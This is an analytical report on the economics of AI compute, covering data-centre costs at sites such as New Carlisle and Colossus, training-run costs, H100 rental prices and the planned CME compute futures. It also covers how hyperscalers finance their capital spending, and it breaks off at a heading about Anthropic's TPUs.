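Dividing a site's total cost by its computing capacity gives a price for computing power, though that price needs careful interpretation. After counting 18 roofed buildings at New Carlisle, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 686,000 H100e, 910 MW of IT power and a cost of $34.5 billion. Adding 20% for cooling and losses, the default for a hyperscaler, gives 1.1 GW of facility power. On these estimates, each H100e cost about $50,000 and needed 1.3 kilowatts of IT power, or 1.6 kilowatts of facility power.

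According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the site had grown to 818,000 H100e and 1,037 MW of IT power by October 2026, at a total cost of $39.3 billion, or about $48,000 per H100e. The table compares it with the two Colossus sites.

| Site and date | H100e | Modelled cost | Cost per H100e | Cost per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | $10.5 billion | $52,500 | $38 million |
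| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 | $38 million |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.11 million | $35.8 billion | $32,000 | $38 million |

On these figures, computing power at New Carlisle cost about 50% more than at Colossus 2. This comparison is unreliable because, as the last column shows, Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, whichever chips it contains. It does this because the average cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. Colossus 2 looks cheaper only because its Blackwell chips do more computing per watt.

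This is a fair approximation for an Nvidia site. In the model, servers and networking at Colossus 1 cost about $7.2 billion, close to the $7 billion that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated for the hardware.

The approximation is probably too high for New Carlisle. The site runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so the price includes no profit for Nvidia. Its 818,000 H100e correspond to about 1.25 million Trainium2 chips. Under the model, each one cost $22,000, including its share of the server and network. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for an H100 in 2025, but a Trainium2 has only two thirds of an H100's rated speed. If the equipment cost half as much, the whole site would cost about $26 billion, or $32,000 per H100e, the same as Colossus 2.

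The power figure is uncertain too. Amazon's standard buildings have no large cooling units outside, so Epoch AI can't estimate their power the usual way and relies on permits and other evidence. It expects its power estimates in general to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that error alone would give a range of $28–55 billion.

News reports give a much lower cost. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) describes the site as an $11 billion campus, with 30 planned buildings and an eventual 2.2 GW of power. That sum is too small to cover the chips. It is close to the $12.4 billion that construction alone would cost under Epoch AI's model at the site's October 2026 size, so it may refer mainly to land, buildings and power equipment.

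Reports also confuse the site with Project Rainier, Amazon's wider programme for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the million Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using in October 2025 were spread over three states. Dividing New Carlisle's cost by a million would therefore give a meaningless price per chip.

New Carlisle is about half finished. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,925 MW of IT power in early 2028, at a total cost of $72.9 billion. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW the same year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $86 billion.

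### The cost of a training run

Training a model on a $5 billion cluster costs less than $5 billion, because the run occupies the chips for weeks or months and the owner can then use them for something else. The cost of the run is the value the cluster loses during that time, plus the electricity.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out a method for calculating this in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They start with the price of the chips, servers and network, and assume that the hardware loses value steadily as better hardware arrives. They charge the run for the value lost while it is using the hardware, then add the energy cost. Accountants call this spreading of a purchase price over time amortisation. In simplified form:

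Cost of run = H × (1 − (1 − d)^t) + E

Here H is the hardware's value at the start, d is the fraction of its value it loses in a year, t is the length of the run in years, and E is the cost of electricity.

The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. By Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network were worth about $3.6 billion. If their value fell 24% a year, in line with the improvement in new hardware, they would lose about 2.2%, or $78 million, during the run. Electricity at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $9 million, for a total of $87 million.

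This leaves out the building and the cost of the money tied up in the site. Epoch AI includes both in a model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. A 29-day share of that, scaled down to the 139 MW that these chips needed, is $94 million. The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The run would cost about $144 million if the equipment lasted three years and about $77 million if it lasted seven. All three figures are a small fraction of the $5.3 billion that the site cost at that stage.

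Better hardware makes a run of a given size cheaper. The same 10^26 FLOP would take less than three days and cost about $58 million on Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size, if the job could use the whole site with the same efficiency.

Developers have used the savings to train larger models. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, while the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year. The two trends cover different years, but longer training runs would help to explain the gap. They would also help to explain why the compute used in the largest runs has grown four to five times a year while the leading machines became only 2.5 times as fast each year. Better utilisation and less precise number formats could account for the rest.

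The cost of more recent runs is harder to estimate, because developers rarely disclose both the number of chips and the length of the run. A cost per day can still be estimated with Epoch AI's annual cost model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth trained on 32,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.1 million a day. Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size would cost $22 million a day, so a 90-day run using the entire site would cost about $2 billion. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of any real run, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor.

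OpenAI's spending also gives a rough upper limit on training costs. In 2024, experiments and other research probably took more than half of what it spent on research and development compute. If the same was true in 2025, when it spent $8 billion, all of its final training runs that year cost less than $4 billion in total.

These sums are also based on the owner's costs. A developer that rents chips pays the owner's profit too, so the same run costs it more. The amortised cost of a final run excludes failed attempts, earlier experiments and researchers' salaries. A headline figure for "the cost of training" a model may include any of these, so two such figures are comparable only if they include the same items.

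## What does an hour of compute cost?

According to one index, renting an Nvidia H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. That is a good price for an owner whose chips are always rented, but slightly too low for one whose chips are idle 40% of the time.

### The owner's cost per hour

The owner has to recover its costs from the hours it manages to rent:

Cost per GPU-hour = (depreciation + return on capital + power and operations) ÷ hours rented

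All amounts are annual. Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the equipment's useful life, and the return on capital is what lenders and shareholders require for the money they have invested in it.

An H100-equivalent that costs $50,000, including its share of the building, depreciates by $10,000 a year if it lasts five years and then has no resale value. Depreciation alone is therefore $1.14 an hour if the chip is in use for all 8,760 hours of the year. The $50,000 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and New Carlisle.

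On average over the five years, about half of the purchase price, or $25,000, is still tied up. A 10% return on that amount is $2,500 a year, or $0.29 an hour. A small operator that has to pay 15% would need $0.43 an hour.

Each H100-equivalent at New Carlisle needs about 1.6 kilowatts of facility power. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.13 an hour at full load. The costs of staff, repairs and insurance vary between operators, and the table includes them at an assumed 2% of the purchase price each year.

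| Cost per rented hour | Every hour rented | 60% of hours rented |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.14 | $1.90 |
| Return on capital | $0.29 | $0.48 |
| Electricity | $0.13 | $0.22 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | $0.11 | $0.19 |
| **Total** | **$1.67** | **$2.79** |

Idle chips draw less power, so the true cost at 60% occupancy is a few cents lower, but empty hours still affect the cost more than any plausible change in the price of electricity. This owner breaks even with 61% of its hours rented at $2.74 an hour, but would need 84% at $2.

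The calculation somewhat overstates the owner's cost because it writes off the building in five years along with the chips. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of owning and running a site with one gigawatt of IT power at $8.5 billion a year. That is about $1.26 an hour for an H100-equivalent that needs 1.3 kilowatts of IT power, as at New Carlisle. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from buildings and power connections that outlast the chips.

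Newer chips were more profitable to rent out in 2026. By the same method, a GB200 at Epoch AI's average site cost of $38 million per megawatt must earn about $2.66 an hour to cover its costs. The similar B200 rented for $5.86 an hour in October, according to Al Bayan. An owner who kept GB200s fully rented at the B200's price would take in 2.2 times its costs, compared with 1.6 times for the H100.

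### On-demand, reserved and whole-site prices

The price of a GPU-hour depends on how long the customer commits. An on-demand customer rents by the hour and can stop at any time. A customer that reserves chips for a year or more pays for them whether it uses them or not. The largest developers sign contracts for whole sites, as Anthropic has done for Colossus 1.

Longer commitments are usually cheaper because the seller no longer risks unsold hours. In the example above, an owner with a contract for every hour could accept $1.67, while an on-demand seller that fills 60% of its hours needs $2.79. The customer takes on the risk instead, since it must pay the agreed price even if rents fall or its plans change. OpenAI's cloud spending at the end of 2025 implied a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, a little below the on-demand rent of an H100 at the time.

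Two Chinese quotes allow a rare direct comparison of one-year and five-year leases. In October 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported that a provider in eastern China was asking 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease. That is 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or a little over $2. A one-year lease in the north-west was on offer at 87,000 yuan a month, so the five-year lease was only 3.4% cheaper.

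That discount is surprisingly small. If rents fell by 24% a year, in line with the improvement in new hardware, the average rent over five years would be 38% below the first year's. The provider either expects H100s to hold their value much better than that or is asking the five-year customer, who hadn't yet signed, for more than it will get.

Most buyers can't compare prices, because sellers negotiate them in private. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, said in CME Group's August 2026 announcement that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity without knowing which had the better deal.

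### H100 rents since the shortage

In 2023 and early 2024, developers wanted more H100s than they could get, and the rent for one reached $8 an hour, according to Al Bayan. It fell below $2 in late 2025. Better hardware can explain only part of the drop, since a 24% annual decline would have left the rent at about $5. The rest probably came from the end of the shortage, as quarterly sales of compute rose from about half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 4 million two years later.

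Rents then rose in 2026, which is unusual for ageing computer hardware. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the H100's price had risen 63% in a month. The figure came from Ornn, a start-up that publishes GPU prices. Rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had doubled since February.

The increase was far from steady. Ornn's H100 rental price rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 on 7 September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

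By mid-October, an index of transactions at neoclouds put the rent of an H100 at $2.74 an hour. The median price advertised by 34 providers was 29% higher, at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $8.00 | Peak reported by Al Bayan |
| Late 2025 | under $2.00 | Low reported by Al Bayan |
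| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| October 2026 | $2.77 | Al Bayan |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |

The table mixes sources, so the apparent fall between September and October may only reflect a change of index. The rise over the year is clearer. In late October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, had found rents up since January by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Every chip the firm followed rented for 9–143% more than if its rent had declined in a straight line over six years.

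Those growth rates may be unreliable. Applied to Ornn's September prices, they imply that in January an H200 rented for about $1.75 an hour and an H100 for $2.43, even though the H200 has the same processor and better memory. Either the gap between them widened sharply after September or the early data were thin. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest in the result because it led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June.

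### Why rents rose in 2026

The simplest explanation is demand from AI agents, especially coding tools, which generate far more text than a chatbot does in a reply. Andreessen Horowitz points to OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, where usage has climbed sharply since the spring. The firm acknowledges that OpenRouter covers only part of demand, and more tokens don't necessarily mean more coding.

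If the figures are right, the rise in the H200's rent is stronger evidence of demand from agents. Agents that keep long texts in memory benefit from the H200's larger and faster memory, and in September customers paid 39% more to rent an H200 than an H100. A general shortage of processors would have raised both rents by similar proportions.

Late deliveries would also push customers towards older chips. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were turning to H100s. This is consistent with Nvidia's accounts, which showed no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects, also reached a gigawatt several months later than Epoch AI first projected.

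Semafor also blames a shortage of memory chips. The shortage limits how many new AI chips Nvidia and its rivals can make, and so how soon customers can replace old ones, though expensive memory doesn't raise the cost of running an H100 that is already installed. Epoch AI had already judged memory to be perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production at the end of 2025, before rents started to climb.

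None of this evidence separates the causes well, and they probably reinforced each other. They have different implications for an owner because Rubin deliveries could end a delay within months, while memory makers need much longer to build new factories.

### What the price indices measure

CME Group's *Compute Futures* describes the indices behind its planned futures contracts as measures of on-demand prices at neoclouds. They exclude hyperscalers and, by design, the prices large developers pay on multi-year contracts. Silicon Data compiles the indices from about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

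Ornn and a third company, Compute Desk, publish competing indices. Compute Desk blends private transactions between companies into a daily price for each type of chip. Critics quoted in *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, object that some indices rely on unverified quotes from retail platforms with little trading.

The companies that produce these prices also have close ties to companies with a financial interest in the result. Carmen Li runs both Silicon Data and its sister company Compute Exchange, a GPU marketplace that supplies some of the data. Kutler lists CME Group's venture arm among Silicon Data's investors. Ornn arranges rentals as well as publishing prices, and Compute Desk's backers include Anthropic, one of the largest buyers of compute. These ties don't show that any index is wrong, but they make independent checks more important, particularly once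 payments depend on an index.

### The CME contracts

CME Group plans to list one futures contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and another on its B200 index. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Term | H100 and B200 contracts |
|---|---|
| Size | 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month |
| Price | US dollars per GPU-hour |
| Smallest price change | $0.01, worth $7.30 per contract |
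| Settlement | Cash |
| Months available | 36 consecutive months |
| Last trading day | Last business day of the contract month |

With cash settlement, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index when a contract ends, and nobody delivers any computing time. At an index price of $2.74, one H100 contract covers about $2,000 of rent.

Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s on demand for one month next summer. It needs 730,000 GPU-hours, so it buys 1,000 contracts for that month at a price of, say, $2.80. If it then rents the chips at exactly the index price, its costs are:

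| | Index rises to $3.60 | Index falls to $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2,628,000 | $1,460,000 |
| Futures | $584,000 gain | $584,000 loss |
| **Net cost** | **$2,044,000** | **$2,044,000** |
| Net cost per hour | $2.80 | $2.80 |

The developer pays $2.80 an hour in both cases. CME Group's published fees for non-members would add $6,850, or about 0.3%. The developer also needs spare cash, because a futures exchange collects losses as they build up, before the month of cheap rent arrives.

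The hedge is less exact if the developer's own rent differs from the index, a problem known as basis risk. If the index rises to $3.60 but the developer's supplier charges $4.00, the developer ends up paying $3.20 an hour. The developer could easily budget for a constant gap of $0.40, but the gap may change unexpectedly, and the October difference between transaction prices and advertised prices suggests that such gaps can be large. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* raises the same concern about customers whose chips, location or contract terms differ from those in the index.

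An AI cloud such as CoreWeave would take the opposite position and sell futures, because it loses money when rents fall. Lenders could do the same to protect the value of chips they hold as collateral, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Large owners would need a very active market. To fix the rent on 100,000 H100s for the full 36 months, an owner would have to sell 3.6 million contracts, worth about $7.2 billion at October's index price. The owner would still have no protection against falling rents in the last two years of a five-year useful life.

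### Delays in the United States

CME Group's compute futures were due to start trading on 5 October 2026 but have not yet traded. The CFTC extended its review because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, then asked CME to voluntarily postpone the launch again, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026).

In November, the Financial Times reported that the CFTC would take at least another 60 days, so the market is unlikely to start before early 2027. According to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, whose account was relayed by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the CFTC wants the market to succeed from its first day and doesn't want Wall Street to rush it. It plans more meetings with the companies that compile the indices. By late October, it had received over 100 responses to its request for comment (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach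 to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported in August that Terry Duffy, CME Group's chief executive, had questioned why the review should take so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product. On Kalshi, traders can bet on whether a chip's rent will reach a given level. In May they saw a 40% chance that a B200 would rent for at least $5.91 that Friday. Such a bet suits a speculator better than a developer, whose losses keep growing as the rent rises.

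Nodal Exchange, a US exchange for electricity futures, announced a rival plan in September for cash-settled contracts on Compute Desk's indices, covering the Hopper and Blackwell generations and later chips (Nodal Exchange, 2026). It hoped to launch them by the end of the year. On 18 November, Nodal and another exchange operator, Architect, were still seeking approval, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

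Nodal's main selling point is that a data-centre operator could hedge its rents and its electricity costs on the same exchange. For the H100 owner in the worked example, electricity is only 8% of the cost, so the compute contracts would provide most of the protection. Nodal's indices may suit some customers better than CME Group's because they reflect private deals as well as on-demand rents. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on Ornn's index.

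For now, anyone who wants ordinary compute futures has to use one of the smaller venues outside the United States.

### Can compute become a commodity?

Supporters of the futures expect them to make data centres cheaper to finance. In CME Group's May 2026 announcement, Don Wilson of the trading firm DRW argues that spending on data centres has been held back because there was no way to hedge. This is hard to believe for the hyperscalers, which have built at record speed without hedging. It is more plausible for smaller operators that pay double-digit interest, since a lender takes less risk when the borrower has fixed its income.

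A public futures price would also be useful to people who never trade. The CFTC notes that the price of compute reflects both the cost of building data centres and the value of what AI systems do with them. Futures prices for 2028 or 2029 would show what traders expect of AI demand. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a better financial market for compute, so that start-ups and academics could get access to large amounts of it.

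Critics doubt that compute can be a commodity because chips age so quickly, whereas a barrel of oil delivered in three years will be much like one delivered today. The last of the 36 monthly H100 contracts planned for October 2026 would have ended in September 2029, seven years after the chip's release. By then few customers may be renting H100s on demand, and an index based on few transactions is less accurate and easier to distort.

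The usual reply is that ageing is one of the risks that owners and lenders most want to hedge. Chips also age more slowly than critics tend to assume. The A100 cost more to rent in October 2026, when it was six years old, than in January. CME Group has a separate contract for each chip, so it can add one for each new generation. But each new contract would draw traders away from the old ones, making it harder for owners of old chips to hedge just when the chips' value was most uncertain.

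The objection that compute is not uniform is harder to answer. Naming a single chip solves only part of the problem, because rents for that chip still vary. Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, says that in other commodity markets the possibility of physical delivery keeps futures prices in line with the price of the commodity. If oil futures become too expensive, a trader can sell them, buy oil and deliver it. Nobody can do that with a cash-settled compute contract, so the contract depends entirely on the index. The CFTC warns in its guidance that a cash-settled contract is much less useful if its settlement price is unreliable.

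Compute Desk hopes to make delivery possible and will spend part of the $45 million it raised in November on the technology. If that works, traders could correct a futures price that had drifted from actual rental prices. They would still need to agree on what counts as an acceptable H100-hour, including its network, location and reliability.

The CFTC is more worried about the market's concentration. US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Wilson replies that Silicon Data's indices draw on many neoclouds and don't depend on the prices of a few hyperscalers. This makes it harder for any one hyperscaler to move the indices directly, but it also leaves out the companies that own most of the compute, so the indices describe a small part of the market. Nvidia also still affects every rent through how many new chips it sells and which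 customers it supplies first.

A dominant supplier doesn't rule out a futures market. Oil futures trade in huge volumes even though a group of producing countries tries to control output. But oil traders have decades of price data and a benchmark they trust, and compute traders have neither yet. Tushar Jain of the investment firm Multicoin Capital, who sits on a CFTC advisory committee, suggested letting companies test new kinds of contract on a small scale first. A trial would show whether an index stays reliable once people trade on it, before much money depends on it.

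Some investors also doubt whether the shortage will last, and two told Newcomer that they had turned down companies in this field partly for that reason. In a glut, owners and lenders would want more protection against falling rents, but they would need someone to take the other side of the trade. A developer that expects cheaper compute next year has little reason to fix its price now, so owners could probably sell their futures only at a steep discount.

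## How much is being invested, and who puts up the money?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them, after about $410 billion in 2025. They used to pay for almost all such spending with the cash their businesses generated. That cash is no longer enough, so bondholders, new shareholders, landlords and private lenders are putting up a growing part.

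### What each company spends

The 2025 figure comes from a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). According to the article, the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 stood at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed over the year.

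| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
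| **Total** | **$114 billion** | **$210 billion** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

The 2025 figures for Amazon and Meta are calculated backward from their growth rates. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so its plan for 2026 is about 70% higher.

The $725 billion matches the sum of the highest figures the companies had given by then: $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion each for Alphabet and Microsoft, and $145 billion for Meta. On the same basis, the October plans come to $740 billion. Amazon and Alphabet added $35 billion between them, while Microsoft's figure fell by $20 billion. Microsoft blames late deliveries from outside data-centre suppliers for the last $5 billion of that fall. The other $15 billion may only reflect a change in which 12 months the figure covers.

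By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, which leaves $205–225 billion of their planned spending for the last quarter. Alphabet would need to spend $63–73 billion of that to meet its plan. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the $515 billion gives about $179 billion for Amazon, so its $220 billion plan implies only about $41 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly half of what it spent in the third. This apparent drop may be partly because Fitzgerald's quarterly figures include finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion is cash spending. Amazon may also exceed its plan.

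Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to rise "significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers. Such forecasts have tended to be too low. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Oracle, unlike the other large spenders, expects its capex to peak in this fiscal year and the next.

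Some of the extra money buys the same equipment at a higher price. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, estimates that spending on processors and servers will roughly double in 2026 to $380 billion, partly because of the memory chip shortage. Capex growth therefore somewhat overstates growth in computing power, although newer chips do more work per dollar.

### Why the totals differ

By the autumn, three totals for 2026 were in circulation. The one that covers four companies falls between the other two, which each cover five.

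| Total for 2026 | Companies | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| over $690 billion (FactSet) | The four and Oracle | Cash payments for property and equipment | Each company's fiscal year |
| $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald) | The four | The companies' own plans | Calendar year |
| close to $800 billion (FactSet) | The four and Oracle | The companies' plans, with finance leases and customer prepayments | Calendar year |

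Including finance leases makes a large difference to investment totals. A finance lease is so long or so complete that accountants treat the tenant much like a buyer. The tenant gets the use of the whole asset but pays little at signing, so counting the lease helps measure how much capacity a company has added but overstates how much cash it has spent so far. Microsoft relies on finance leases more than the others do, so its total depends most on whether they are counted.

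Because spending is rising so fast, annual capex figures depend on when the year ends. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. If capex grows 80% a year, a company spends about a quarter less in the 12 months to June than in the calendar year ending that December.

None of these totals is purely AI spending. Amazon's includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The totals also leave out much AI spending, since SpaceX, CoreWeave and the Chinese companies aren't among the five. When a hyperscaler rents a building from an outside developer on an ordinary lease, the building's cost appears in the developer's capex. Equipment owned by a special-purpose vehicle may not appear in any of these companies' capex.

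According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so 1.4% is an annual rate of more than $400 billion. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in that quarter, or $530 billion at an annual rate, but some of that went abroad or on other things. The 1.4% overstates how much this spending added to American output, because the United States imports most of its AI chips and imports don't add to GDP.

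### Has capex overtaken cash flow?

Operating cash flow is the cash a business's operations generate, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow, because it pays for a server at once but depreciates it over several years.

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared cash capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by 38% a year, so a company that spends 72% of its cash flow on capex will spend all of it a year later. Extended forward, the trend lines for the five companies' combined capex and cash flow crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the cash-flow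 trend moved the crossing to anywhere from roughly the second quarter to the fourth, and adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter.

The companies have since reported their third-quarter results.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
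| Microsoft | – | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |
| Amazon | – | $78.7 billion | about −$31 billion (estimate) | mid-2026 |

The figures for Alphabet come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), those for Meta from TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026), and those for Microsoft from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, so adding it to free cash flow doesn't give operating cash flow.

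In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the 12 months to September. For the 12 months to June, free cash flow was −$7.6 billion, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026). The $34.8 billion drop between these totals is the difference in free cash flow between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the 2025 quarter was average for its year, at about $4 billion, free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about −$31 billion.

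On that estimate, the four companies' combined free cash flow was about -$24 billion, so the crossing did happen in the third quarter. This holds even if the Amazon estimate is far off, because the total would have stayed above zero only if Amazon's free cash flow had exceeded $27 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon made only $14.8 billion in the whole year to that September. Including Oracle would probably widen the shortfall, since its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May, according to The Next Web.

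However, cash flow in a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet's was reduced by a $5.2 billion European fine, though the company would have been about $4 billion short even without it. Amazon collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, so the four companies' combined quarterly figure could briefly turn positive again. Over the full 12 months, they still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $151 billion a quarter earlier and $209 billion a year earlier.

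Capex overtook operating cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta well before their own trends implied it would. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The gap between capex and operating cash flow will probably widen. Reuters found that analysts expected the five companies' annual capex to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

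### Savings, bonds and new shares

A company that spends more cash than it generates can first draw on its savings. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the quarter ending in September, but it had $265 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough to cover seven years of shortfalls that size. It still raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, more than four times the shortfall. FactSet suggests that companies may raise money early to avoid competing for investors with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both expected to go public.

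Borrowing has grown fastest. The five hyperscalers' debt rose by an amount equal to 9% of their capex in their 2024 fiscal years and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, when it reached about $700 billion, according to FactSet. LaC News24 reports that the companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

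Four of the five companies can easily carry their debt for now. It is at most about equal to one year of their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and lower after subtracting their cash. But bond investors have become slightly less eager. They bid for 2.5 times the amount on sale in a recent $25 billion Amazon bond issue, compared with 3.2 times for an issue in March.

Oracle is in a weaker position because it has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of new equity in its 2026 fiscal year. On 9 July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds can't hold bonds rated below investment grade, so another cut would make borrowing much harder. In October, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year, according to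 CNA.

Selling shares avoids interest payments and the risk of default, but leaves each existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Large technology companies had rarely raised money this way. In June 2026, Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale, the largest ever by a listed company, according to FactSet. Of this, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion of shares would be sold gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. This indirectly helps fund capex, because Alphabet would otherwise pay those taxes from its own cash. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares from January, according to AktienCheck's *Meta-Aktie* (2026), so that it can raise capital without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

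### Leases and joint ventures

A hyperscaler can also let someone else build the data centre. An outside developer borrows the money, often from private-credit funds, which lend directly to companies and, unlike banks, don't take deposits. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the developer uses the rent to repay its lenders. The hyperscaler then makes annual payments instead of spending the capex upfront.

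A lease doesn't appear as a liability on the balance sheet until it starts. FactSet counts about $820 billion of such lease-related commitments across the five companies, more than their total debt. Oracle is the most exposed, with leases of 15 to 19 years that total almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027. The chips in those buildings will wear out or become outdated long before the leases end, so Oracle will have to pay for several generations of equipment or find another use for the space.

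Meta uses a variation on this for sites in Louisiana and Texas. It owns 20% of each project and will contribute 20% of the expected $41 billion cost, or about $8 billion. Outside investors put up the other $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 for Texas and 2029 for Louisiana.

Companies also commit to purchases in advance. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, on top of $152 billion in leases yet to begin and other obligations. These cover inventory and energy as well as AI chips. But the sum is more than four times Alphabet's capex plan for 2026, so Alphabet couldn't easily cut its spending if demand were weaker than expected.

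### Anthropic's $34.5 billion of TPUs

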